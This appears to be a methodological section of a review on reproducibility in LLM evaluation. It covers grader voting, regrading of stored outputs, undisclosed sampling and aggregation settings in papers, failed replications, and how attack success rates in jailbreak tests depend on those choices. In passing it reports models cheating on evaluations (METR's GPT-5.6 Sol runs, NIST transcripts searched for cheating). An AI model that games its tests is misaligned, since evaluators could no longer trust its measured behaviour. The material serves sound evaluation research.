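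Majority voting is easier to justify for a grader than for the model under test, where it hides harmful answers the model gave. A grader's minority verdicts on a fixed text are more likely to be mistakes. If a split comes from ambiguous grading criteria, the team can average the votes instead, so that an output with two "harmful" votes out of three counts as two-thirds of a harmful output.

Voting can also reduce a bias in the measured rate of rare behavior. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful and the grader randomly gets 5% of its verdicts wrong in each direction. The measured rate is 6.8%, because there are far more safe outputs to misjudge than harmful ones. Grading more outputs only makes this wrong figure more precise, but taking the majority of three independent votes on each output lowers it to 2.7%.

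More votes bring diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single vote matched the grader's own 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three votes, and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15. These figures measure repeatability rather than accuracy, since the 50-vote majority may be wrong.

Voting also helps only if the votes can differ, and at temperature 0, three votes from the same grader will mostly be identical. Li and colleagues suggest that a majority of several votes at a higher temperature may be more robust than a single vote at a low one. Another option is to combine different models, as *HealthBench-Psych* did with graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This can cancel errors that only one of them makes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that such panels agreed better with people and were harder to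 mislead, but apologies influenced even the best panel.

### Regrading stored outputs

If a team reruns a whole experiment and gets different verdicts, it can't tell whether the difference came from the model's outputs or the grader. It can instead store the outputs and grade each one at least twice with the same grader, prompt and settings. Since the outputs are fixed, any change in verdict comes from the grader.

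Suppose that, on one prompt, 20% of a model's outputs are clearly harmful, 60% are clearly safe, and the grader judges the other 20% harmful half the time. The measured rate of harmful outputs is 30%.

| Comparison | Chance that the two verdicts differ | Variance of one verdict (half of that) |
|---|---|---|
| The same output, graded twice | 10% | 0.05 |
| Two outputs for the same prompt, each graded once | 42% | 0.21 |

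The variance is half the chance of disagreement because two independent verdicts with probability q differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and one verdict has variance q(1 − q). The grader therefore contributes 0.05 of the total variance of 0.21, or about 24%, and the model contributes the remaining 0.16.

Researchers can use this calculation to decide whether to collect extra votes. Averaging three votes per output cuts the grader's share to 0.017 and the total to 0.177, which improves precision as much as drawing 19% more outputs. The extra votes are worthwhile if each output is an agent run that takes hours and each vote costs a fraction of a cent. If outputs are quick and inexpensive to produce, drawing more of them will usually help more.

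Regrading is especially important for studies of whether a model answers consistently. If a model gives five safe outputs and the grader has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each, the verdicts will be mixed about 23% of the time. Without regrading, a researcher could mistake this for instability in the model.

*RubricCraft* (2026), a study of automatically written grading criteria, grades the same outputs three times with one grader configuration and reports how often the verdicts change. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching turned off. A cache returns the stored verdict instead of running the grader again, so it would make any grader look perfectly repeatable.

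*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested the whole grading process in this way. Its grader, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, regraded a complete set of HealthBench answers on another day, after the researchers had cleared all caches and switched to a different project and access key. Some individual comparisons changed between win, tie and loss, but the conclusions drawn from the totals stayed the same. Because the same model graded both times, the check could not detect errors that the model makes consistently.

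Regrading also helps a team decide which outputs to review by hand when time is limited. Reviewers can start with the outputs whose verdicts changed, since these show where the criteria are unclear. They should also read a random sample of outputs with unanimous verdicts, because that is the only way to find mistakes the grader repeats every time.

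## What papers leave out and how this hinders replication

Other researchers can repeat an experiment only if they know its settings, so nobody can check a result if the paper leaves them out, however carefully the team chose them. Several surveys have counted how often papers report these settings. The most detailed surveys cover software engineering, where researchers use language models heavily for tasks such as writing and repairing code.

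### How often papers state their settings

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) covers a sample of 85 articles from two leading conferences of 2024. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) covers 286 papers from three conferences since 2022.

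| Detail stated in the paper | Angermeir's 85 articles | Korn's 286 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 77 (91%) | 264 (92%) |
| At least some of the prompts | 50 (59%) | 199 (70%) |
| Temperature | 29 (34%) | 131 mentions (at most 46%) |
| Other sampling settings | 14 (16%) | 29 mentions of top-p (at most 10%) |

Korn and colleagues counted mentions of each setting, so the number of papers that mention a setting could be slightly lower than its count. They found only 33 mentions of an output token limit, so at most 12% of the papers mentioned one.

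Only 47 of the 286 papers (16%) gave the exact version of the model. Korn's team did not count a name such as "GPT-3.5" as exact, because OpenAI has released several dated versions under it. This rule probably overstates the problem for open models, whose name and size often identify a single set of weights. The team also surveyed 105 reviewers for the same conferences, and version details were among the points where papers fell furthest short of their expectations.

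*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined databases of results instead of papers. It combined 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, top-p or the token limit. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside party's records contained 16.6% of the required fields and the developer's contained none.

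These figures describe what reached the databases, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original paper or code. But most people who compare models see only the database entry. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, and without the settings a reader can't tell why. Most results can't be compared this way, because only one party reported 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

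Missing details also make it hard to choose between two published numbers. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose scores for the same model on a programming benchmark differed by about ten points. The scores came from different agent software, and the official version of that software had changed in the meantime. Moghadasi and Ghaderi still did not know which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

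Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited 12 well-known benchmark papers, and only two fully disclosed how the authors had sampled from the models. The standard was demanding. A paper that stated only "greedy decoding" received half credit, because the phrase doesn't specify the software that ran the model, the token limit or the aggregation rule. The paper that introduced the programming benchmark SWE-bench reported greedy decoding and one attempt per problem. They also marked it down for omitting top-p and top-k, which have no effect under greedy decoding. One person did all the scoring, so a second auditor might have been more lenient.

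Authors who compare models often rely on other people's scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used language models to read 40 technical reports on open models and found only eight whose authors had rerun the competing models under one setup. In the others, a difference between two models' scores could partly reflect different settings.

### When researchers tried to repeat the experiments

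Angermeir and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results in their sample. Their paper gives several success rates, and the denominators differ because the team narrowed the sample in stages.

| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to provide complete, working code and data | 18 |
| Could be run, after repairs | 5 |
| Reproduced in part | 2 |
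| Reproduced in full | 0 |

All five completed replications therefore failed. The other 64 articles that used OpenAI models may be correct, but nobody could check them this way. The sample was probably better than average, since the seven articles from the second conference were included only because reviewers had given their code and data a badge. About half of the articles with a badge for reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

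The team ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. It treated an original result as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the new results. These are some of the comparisons:

| Result | Originally reported | Middle 95% of new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs correctly translated from Python | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Programs correctly translated from Go | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
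| Precision in finding security flaws | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Accuracy in finding security flaws | 51.8% | 50.3% to 53.8% |
| One score for sorting system logs | 0.968 | 0.971 to 0.990 |

Whether a result meets the criterion depends heavily on how much the new runs vary. The reported precision counts as reproducible, but so would any figure from 54% to 81%. The log-sorting score fails, although it is outside the range by only 0.003. Readers therefore need to consider the size of the differences along with the counts of successful and failed replications.

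The translation results clearly failed to replicate, and random variation doesn't explain the gap. In 15 runs, the share of programs correctly translated from Python never exceeded 56%, far below the original 79.9%. The original paper named GPT-4 but not its version, so Angermeir's team chose one from June 2023. They also had to build their own environment for running the translated programs. Either the model version or the environment could have caused the gap, as could something else, and the published materials aren't enough to separate these causes.

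In another case the main conclusion changed. The original study found that adding certain information to a prompt helped models summarize code in Java, Python and PHP. In the replication, the method still helped slightly in Java but made the summaries worse in Python and PHP. Most of the original experiments used a model that OpenAI had since retired, so the team could repeat only a part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, again without knowing the version.

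These replications don't show how much an unreported temperature hinders replication. Only three of the 18 sets of code that looked complete left the temperature unset, so a replicator could often find the value in the code even if the article omitted it. Ten of the 18 did not fix the exact model version. The most common obstacles were problems such as missing scripts and unspecified library versions. Angermeir and colleagues found no feature, including a badge or a fixed model version, that was associated with successful replication, but five studies are too few to detect one.

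### What safety papers disclose

No survey of this kind appears to exist for AI safety papers. The nearest equivalent is much smaller and covers developers' own reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) to check the sections on chemical and biological risks in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were released in spring 2025, a few months before the standard.

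None of the three reports fully described elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance. Disclosure in the o3 report varied by test. It at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three developers used the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison.

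Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports from that period were probably less detailed. The findings are also more than a year old, and newer reports may include more. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, for instance, gives attack success rates at several attempt counts.

Some safety papers publish nearly everything a replicator needs. The next table covers six studies, four of them from earlier sections. The right-hand column lists what a replicator would still have to find out or calculate.

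| Study | Settings or rules stated | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *Biases in the Blind Spot* | Temperature, top-p, seed and token limit for the tested models; separate settings for the auxiliary models | Little, though OpenAI's reasoning models allow no temperature except 1 |
| *Audit Without Verification* | Model name, temperature, token limit and output format for each role | The temperature of two models that ran at the provider's default |
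| *When No Benchmark Exists* | Six sampling settings for models run locally; exact software revisions | The default settings of GPT-5; the effect of hardware, which varied |
| Larsen's study of refusals | Four temperatures, five seeds at each, top-p and top-k off; temperature 0 for one grader | The effect of the other grader's default temperature |
| Huang's jailbreak study | 49 decoding configurations, eight samples from each, and the rule for picking one | How often a single sample succeeds |
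| *Emergent Misalignment* | Coherence and alignment cutoffs | The rate among all answers, which depends on how many were incoherent |

*Audit Without Verification* (2026) tests whether language models can check the work of a chain of other AI agents. These agents, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 512 tokens. Two of the models that checked them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had a limit of 6,000 tokens and no temperature setting, because the interfaces did not accept one. The paper also discloses that the 6,000-token limit replaced an earlier one of 4,000. Most papers give only the final value, so readers can't tell whether the authors changed it.

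*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares models' safety without a set of correct answers. For the models that ran on local machines, it lists a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8, a top-k of 20 and several less common settings, including a presence penalty of 1.5. Readers would be unlikely to guess that penalty, and a replicator who copied only the temperature would sample from a different distribution. For GPT-5, the paper states only that it used the default parameters, which OpenAI could change before anyone repeats the work.

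Disclosure also lets other people find mistakes. Because Huang's team had described both procedures, Chouldechova and colleagues could show that the comparison of 89% with 31% used two different aggregation rules. If Huang's team had reported only the two percentages, the comparison would have been just as misleading but much harder to challenge.

Published safety results are hard to combine when their settings differ. *EvalSafetyGap* compiles public evidence on ten models from sources that used different prompts, graders and numbers of attempts. It warns that its table can't support a confirmatory comparison, which would require fixed model versions and a common procedure.

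### A failed replication with nothing wrong on either side

Suppose a paper tests 100 harmful requests and reports an attack success rate of 40%. The authors drew ten samples for each request and counted the request as a success if any of the ten was harmful, but they did not mention this rule. A second team sends each request once. If all the requests have the same per-prompt rate p, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.40, so p = 1 − 0.60^(1/10) = 0.05

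The second team should therefore find about 5 harmful answers, or 5%. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 100 runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the team will reasonably conclude that chance can't explain the difference. It may suspect that the provider has made the model safer, or that the first team's grader was too quick to label answers harmful. Using more requests, such as 1,000, would only narrow the interval and make the disagreement look even more certain.

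Even if the second team guesses the rule, it can't convert one rate into the other, because the conversion depends on how the per-prompt rates vary, as these three possibilities show.

| Per-prompt rates | Any-of-10 rate | Rate with one sample per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 40% | 5% |
| 14.9% on half of the requests, 0% on the rest | 40% | 7.4% |
| 100% on 40 requests, 0% on the other 60 | 40% | 40% |

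An any-of-10 rate of 40% is consistent with any mean rate from 5% to 40%. In the last row, the replication would succeed despite the missing rule, and neither team would learn that they had measured different things.

If the first team kept its 1,000 verdicts, it can settle the matter in minutes without new samples. In the first row, about 50 of the verdicts are "harmful", so the mean rate is 5%, which matches the second team's result.

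A missing temperature is harder to deal with. Suppose the second team learns about the any-of-10 rule and draws ten samples per request, but at temperature 0.7 instead of the original 1. If the model replies with a single token, "refuse" or "comply", and complies 5% of the time at temperature 1, it will comply 1.5% of the time at 0.7, and the any-of-10 rate will be about 14%. The first team's stored verdicts can't explain this result because they don't show what the model does at 0.7.

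### Which omissions stored data can repair

The next table ranks papers' omissions from easiest to hardest to repair, assuming the original team is willing to share its files.

| Omitted detail | What stored data can do | What the team must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | Readers can recalculate the result under any rule | A verdict for every sample, labeled by prompt |
| Exclusions | Readers can put discarded runs back or calculate bounds | The discarded runs and the reason for each |
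| Number of samples | Readers can count them and simulate a smaller number, but not a larger one | Every sample |
| Grader and its settings | Readers can grade the outputs again | The full text of every output |
| Token limit | Readers can simulate a lower limit, but not a higher one | The full text and the finish reasons |
| Model version | Readers can identify the model, but may not be able to run it | The version name and date of each response |
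| Temperature, top-p, top-k and effort | Usually nothing beyond identifying the values; other values need new samples | The request as sent |

Aggregation comes first because it needs the least data, only a prompt number and a verdict for each sample. A file of these contains no harmful text, so a team can publish it even when it has to withhold the outputs. If the file records only whether each prompt succeeded at least once, nobody can calculate the mean success rate from it.

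Stored files can also correct the count of completed runs. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined a test that should have produced 300 written reports from models that interpret medical images. A count based on the logs gave 299, but this included two empty files that the software had recorded as successful, so only 297 reports existed.

A team that excludes data based on scores should keep the scores as well as the final labels. If a study of emergent misalignment stores the coherence and alignment scores of every answer, readers can change either cutoff or use all answers as the denominator. METR could produce three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because it still had the runs in which the model cheated.

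Regrading stored outputs can reveal errors that a description of the grader would not. Chouldechova's team gives an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers 50% of the time, and a grader correctly grades about 80% of each system's outputs. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Human labels on a sample of each system's stored outputs would expose this problem, but the grader's name, temperature and overall accuracy would not.

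If the original grader is no longer available, a replicator who regrades the texts must use a different one. They can estimate the effect of the change by comparing the new verdicts with the stored ones, since the texts are the same.

If outputs were generated with a limit of 4,096 tokens, a researcher can estimate the effect of a 512-token limit by cutting the stored texts after 512 tokens and grading them again. This works unless the model knew its limit and adjusted its answer to fit. Extending an output that stopped too early requires running the model again.

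Temperature is a partial exception in two cases. When an answer is a single token and the team has stored the probabilities of all the possible answers, anyone can recalculate them for another temperature, as in the example with 5% and 1.5%. And if the model is open, a researcher can estimate the missing temperature by finding the one at which the stored texts are most probable, though this wouldn't show what the model would have done at a different temperature.

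Other parts of the test can also be impossible to change afterwards. In the virology test, OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators later required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hidden o3's progress. Reanalyzing the original answers could not have revealed the difference, because the models had never attempted the harder task.

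Agents that use search engines or databases raise a similar problem, since the same query may return different documents later. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers on multi-step systems. They list saved copies of retrieved documents and records of intermediate steps among the materials that replicators may need.

Even with a complete archive, someone who recalculates a result after seeing the data can choose the rule that gives the preferred answer. The radiology audit found a complete, technically suitable subset of the data but published no new ranking from it because nobody had planned that analysis. Many archives are also incomplete. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with attack success rates often cannot be corrected afterwards unless very detailed data were logged. They ran their own experiments because the existing logs were not sufficient.

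### Retired models and changed interfaces

Even complete reporting doesn't help a replicator who can no longer access the model. Angermeir's team tried to repeat 18 studies about a year after their publication and found that at least four relied on models that had been retired. Model retirement was the only major obstacle specific to commercial language models, and the team could not overcome it.

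*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) raises the same problem over a much shorter period. The study ranked eight model variants by how consistently they identified the parts of a prompt, and its self-audit covers whether anyone could still rerun the study ten weeks later. Because the raw outputs are public, other researchers can check the calculations and the ranking without access to the models. They would need the models to find out whether new outputs would give the same ranking.

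Providers can also redirect a general model name to a newer version without telling users, so two papers written six months apart may both name "GPT-4o" but describe different models. For this reason, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask authors to report the date of each run. OpenAI promises that its dated versions don't change, but Angermeir and colleagues could not test this because so few studies had used them.

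When a replicator moves to a newer model, the interface may no longer accept the original settings. Someone repeating the agent experiment in *Audit Without Verification* with Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5 could not set the temperature to the original 0.7. Both the model and the sampling would change, so either could cause a different result. If one of the original models is still available, the replicator can first run it with the original settings. A matching result would suggest that the new code and grader work like the old ones, so a different result on the newer model would more likely come from the model or its sampling.

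Open models avoid part of this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. Angermeir and colleagues suggest that studies of commercial models include an open model for comparison. About half of the 85 articles they examined had not done this, and they did not test whether it improves replication. Studies that use open models still need to report settings, since different programs for running the same model can treat stopping rules and batches differently.

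## Testing and reporting the settings

A team can measure how much a result depends on its settings by changing them and recalculating the result. The team first names the target quantity and fixes the main settings, then does the main run and stores every raw output. It then varies the settings and reports the main result along with the range of results across settings. If the team tried several settings before naming the target, the results could influence what it claimed to have been measuring.

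Official guidance covers parts of this procedure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It builds on a draft by the US standards agency, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened for comment in January 2026. Both documents deal with automated tests, mostly of what models can do. The Network's guidance explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, which make up much of safety research. Its advice on settings and logs is just as useful for that work, but a safety team can't claim to be following a standard written for its kind of test.

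### Before the main run

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the target of a jailbreak test in three parts: which outputs count as a success, which population of requests the prompts represent, and what conditions the attacker works under. They say comparing tests with different targets is like comparing two-year survival on a new medical treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients were studied.

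A team might write down "the average probability that the new version complies with a harmful request of this kind, when a user sends it once at temperature 1". This settles the temperature and the aggregation rule, but the team still needs a rule for unscorable runs.

It then fixes the remaining settings and specifies which result will be the main one. The International Network considers preregistration best practice, which here means approving the experiments and a draft report before work on the tested model begins. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a test's author can record part of this commitment in Inspect by declaring one number as the headline metric. Otherwise, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score, so the headline result may depend on the order of the metrics.

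Prompts and settings should be tuned on items that aren't used for the final result, though a team that tests a model at its deployed settings has little to tune. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. That final share is often too small for a safety test. Keeping only 50 of 200 items for the final result would roughly double its standard error compared with using all 200.

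The team should also record which settings it tried and discarded, and why. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) that researchers don't usually report every prompt they tried, which leaves room for honest error and selective reporting.

### What to log for each sample

The table lists the fields that a team should store for every sample and compares them with Inspect's log and two other existing formats. One is OpenAI's record of a sample in an evaluation run, as reproduced by LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications. The other is Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results described in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

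| Field | What to record | Where existing formats keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated name, and any fallback model that answered | Inspect: model and fallbacks; OpenAI: model |
| Route | The provider or intermediary | Inspect: any custom web address; Every Eval Ever: hosted service or local software |
| Date | The time of each response | Inspect: start and end of each sample |
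| Settings requested | Temperature, top-p, top-k, token limit, effort and penalties | Inspect: generation settings, including changes during the run; OpenAI: temperature, top-p and token limit |
| Settings accepted | The result of a test of the route, or "unknown" | Inspect: no separate field, but free-form metadata can hold it |
| Seed | The value, or "none" | OpenAI: seed |
| Stop reason | Finished, cut off, blocked or lost to an error | OpenAI: finish reason and error; Inspect: any limit or error that halted the sample |
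| Raw text | The whole output | Inspect and OpenAI: output messages; Every Eval Ever: optional |
| Grader verdict | Every vote, with the grader's version and settings | Inspect: scores, with a history of any edits |

Each record also needs a prompt number and a sample number, so that readers can apply other aggregation rules.

The "accepted" field takes the most work because it requires comparing temperatures 0 and 1, as described earlier. Request logs can't replace that test, and they may be incomplete. Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, although UK AISI's *Log Files* describes an option to keep them all.

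A record can also meet a format's requirements but be of little use for reanalysis. Every Eval Ever makes prompt-by-prompt outputs optional, so a valid record may contain only a total. EvalEval, the project behind the Evaluation Cards discussed earlier, asks for seven setup items: decoding, reasoning budget, output length, test software and version, context handling, test set and attempts. Exclusions aren't on the list, and a safety team should add them.

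The version of the test software belongs in the log because updates can change results. One update to Inspect, UK AISI's test software, fixed a fault that had cut off long Gemini responses at an output cap. Two teams with the same token limit could therefore have had different truncation rates if one ran its tests before the update and the other after. Inspect records the versions of its software packages, the exact revision of the test code, and whether the code had uncommitted changes.

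The International Network asks for full logs of both the tested model and the grader. Stored transcripts allow someone to regrade the outputs, and they can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for during the run. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had language models search its transcripts for cheating because there were too many for people to read.

### A grid of 36 results

Suppose a team tests two methods of safety training. It sends 200 harmful requests to the original model and to the version produced by each method, and draws ten samples per request at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). It then applies three aggregation rules (mean rate, any-of-5 and majority vote) and three exclusion rules (count unscorable runs as safe, drop them, or count them as harmful). This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 results for each method.

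Only changing the temperature requires new outputs. At each temperature, all nine combinations of aggregation and exclusion rules use the same 2,000 verdicts from each version, so four sets of runs produce 36 results. Inspect can do some of the recalculation. UK AISI's *inspect log* documents a command that excludes samples from a finished log, records who excluded them and why, and recalculates the metrics. The command overwrites the log file, so the team should work on a copy.

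In this invented example, the original model complies with 40 of the requests nearly every time (100%, 96%, 92% and 90% at the four temperatures). It complies with another 60 borderline requests occasionally (0%, 6%, 8% and 10%) and never with the remaining 100. Method A makes the model always refuse 24 of the first 40, and Method B makes it always refuse the 60 borderline ones. In every version of the model, a random 2% of outputs can't be scored. The team decides in advance that a method "works" if it lowers the rate by at least 5 points.

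The table gives the reduction in points, leaving out sampling noise. "Safe", "dropped" and "harmful" are the three ways of treating unscorable runs.

| Rule and temperature | A, safe | A, dropped | A, harmful | B, safe | B, dropped | B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean, 0.3 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mean, 0.7 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
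| Mean, 1 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Any-of-5, 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Any-of-5, 0.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Any-of-5, 0.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Any-of-5, 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Majority, each of the four temperatures | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Method A works in all 36 cells, so a reader can conclude that its benefit doesn't depend on these three choices and that the finding applies both to users who ask once and to those who keep trying. However, the cells share the same requests, and many share the same outputs, so they are not 36 independent confirmations.

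Method B works in 9 cells, which are the any-of-5 results at the three temperatures above 0. It therefore protects against someone who asks five times but makes little difference to someone who asks once. A different set of nine cells would support a different conclusion. If they had been all the results at temperature 1, the finding would apply only to a model running at about that temperature. If they had been scattered with no pattern, they would suggest noise.

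Method B also shows why a team should calculate the whole grid instead of changing one setting at a time. If the baseline is the mean rate at temperature 0, changing only the temperature lowers the rate by at most 3.0 points, and changing only the aggregation rule does not lower it. The effect appears when both change. Chouldechova's team found a similar interaction in real data, where only the any-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

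The exclusion rule hardly matters in this example because the same small share of runs is unscorable for every version. If 12% of outputs were unscorable after Method A, compared with 2% before, counting them as harmful would shrink the reduction in the mean rate at temperature 1 from 10.6 to 1.6 points. The team would then have to read the unscorable outputs before claiming success.

A finding that holds in every cell of the grid can still be wrong, because the grader and the prompts are the same in all of them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had language models in ten configurations label legislators' tweets as civil or uncivil, then estimated the difference in civility between the two US parties. All ten estimates had the opposite sign from the one based on human labels, and eight were statistically significant.

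### Picking the most striking cell afterwards

If the team published only each method's best cell, Method B would show a reduction of 12.3 points and Method A 12.0. Readers would think B was slightly better, although it fails in 27 of its 36 cells. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because each figure would be correct for its own cell.

Sampling noise makes this worse. If a method has no effect and the team tests it once at each of four temperatures, using a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% when the errors are independent. Choosing among nine combinations of rules at each temperature raises that chance further. The selected estimate also tends to be too large. If the true effect is zero and each of the four estimates has a standard error of 2 points, the largest will average about 2.1 points.

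The team can still investigate a surprising cell. It should label the result as exploratory, then name that cell as the main result before testing it again on new outputs.

### A model methods paragraph

The following paragraph describes the test of Method A. The main result is the mean rate at temperature 1 with unscorable runs dropped.

> We estimated the mean rate of harmful compliance before (v1.0) and after (v1.1) safety training. On 14–16 September 2026, we sent each of 200 requests ten times to each version through the developer's API, with temperature 1, top-p 1, top-k off, a 4,096-token limit and no seed. A pilot confirmed that the API applied the temperature setting. We graded each output once with G-2 (August 2026 version, temperature 0) and dropped unscorable outputs (40 of 2,000 per version). Compliance fell by 10.8 points (95% interval 6.6–15.0, clustered by request), from 21.0%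 to 10.2%. Across 36 preregistered combinations of temperature, aggregation and exclusion rules, the reduction ranged from 10.6 to 12.0 points.

For a reasoning model, the paragraph would also give the effort setting and the average number of reasoning tokens. The confidence interval of 6.6 to 15.0 covers the uncertainty from having only 200 requests and ten samples of each. The range at the end, 10.6 to 12.0, shows how the result varies with the choice of settings and is not a second confidence interval. Here the choice of requests matters more than the settings, so the next improvement should be to add more requests.

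A paper on Method B would report a reduction of 3.0 points with a range of 0 to 12.3. The range alone doesn't show where the large effects are, so the paper should add that only the any-of-5 results above temperature 0 reached the 5-point threshold.

### When a replication succeeds

Two careful teams will rarely get identical rates from a model that samples its answers. In a book chapter, the political scientists Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose counting a replication as successful if its estimates fall within preset margins of the original results. They give two standard deviations of the reported mean as an example, and ask for comparable margins for the spread of results, disagreement on individual items and any later statistics based on the model's labels. They wrote the proposal for studies that use models to label texts, but the same reasoning applies to safety tests.

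The example margin of two standard deviations can be too narrow or too wide. In one of their tasks, three runs of the model Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so a new run would have to score between 0.511 and 0.515 to pass. A score of 0.518 would fail, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. In very noisy studies, the margin is so wide that almost any new result would pass. The teams should therefore also state the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

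The margin has to allow for noise in both studies. If each team runs the experiment once with the same standard error, the difference between their results has a standard error √2 times as large. With a margin of two standard errors of the original result, about 16% of replications would fail even if nothing had changed.

For Method A, the margin for judging a replication depends on whether the second team reuses the original requests. If it does, and draws as many samples, the two estimated reductions should differ by no more than about 1.7 points in 95% of cases. If it uses 200 new requests of the same kind, the margin is about 6 points. A reduction of 8 points instead of 10.8 would therefore count as a failed replication on the original requests but a successful one on new requests.

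Teams that use the same requests should compare the compliance rate for each request as well as the mean. Two runs can both have a mean of 21% while the model complies with different requests, which would suggest that the model or the grader has changed.

### The objections of cost and harmful outputs

Testing four temperatures takes four times as many outputs as testing one, which is a serious objection when each sample is a long agent run. A team can reduce the total by drawing fewer samples at the temperatures that are not part of the main result. With ten samples per request at temperature 1 and six at each of the other three, the example takes 5,600 outputs per version instead of 8,000. Drawing six samples instead of ten would hardly reduce precision, since the standard error of Method A's reduction at temperature 1 would be about 2.2 points either way. Five would be too few, because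 dropping one unscorable run would make the any-of-5 rate impossible to estimate for that request.

The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. They could start with logging and the nine combinations of rules at one temperature, which require almost no resources. They could then test a second temperature, preferably the deployed default if the main run used something else.

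Storage is rarely a good reason to discard outputs. The 16,000 outputs for two versions of the model would take about 32 megabytes as plain text if they averaged 500 tokens. Agent transcripts are much longer, but UK AISI reports that Inspect's default file format typically takes an eighth as much space as plain JSON, and that later changes made logs from typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

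Harmful outputs are a better reason for caution, because a file of successful answers about weapons or malware could help the people the test is meant to guard against. This is a reason to withhold the text from publication, but researchers can still keep it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend releasing everything that licenses and ethics allow, with exceptions for confidentiality, security and the limits of informed consent.

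A safety team can publish the prompt numbers, settings, stop reasons and verdicts, which are enough to recalculate all 36 cells. It can keep the text in restricted storage and let approved reviewers regrade a random sample. If the team also publishes a cryptographic hash of each withheld output (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text), those reviewers can check that they have the original. The team should build the public file from selected fields instead of exporting Inspect's sample summaries, because these include the request text, which may itself be dangerous.
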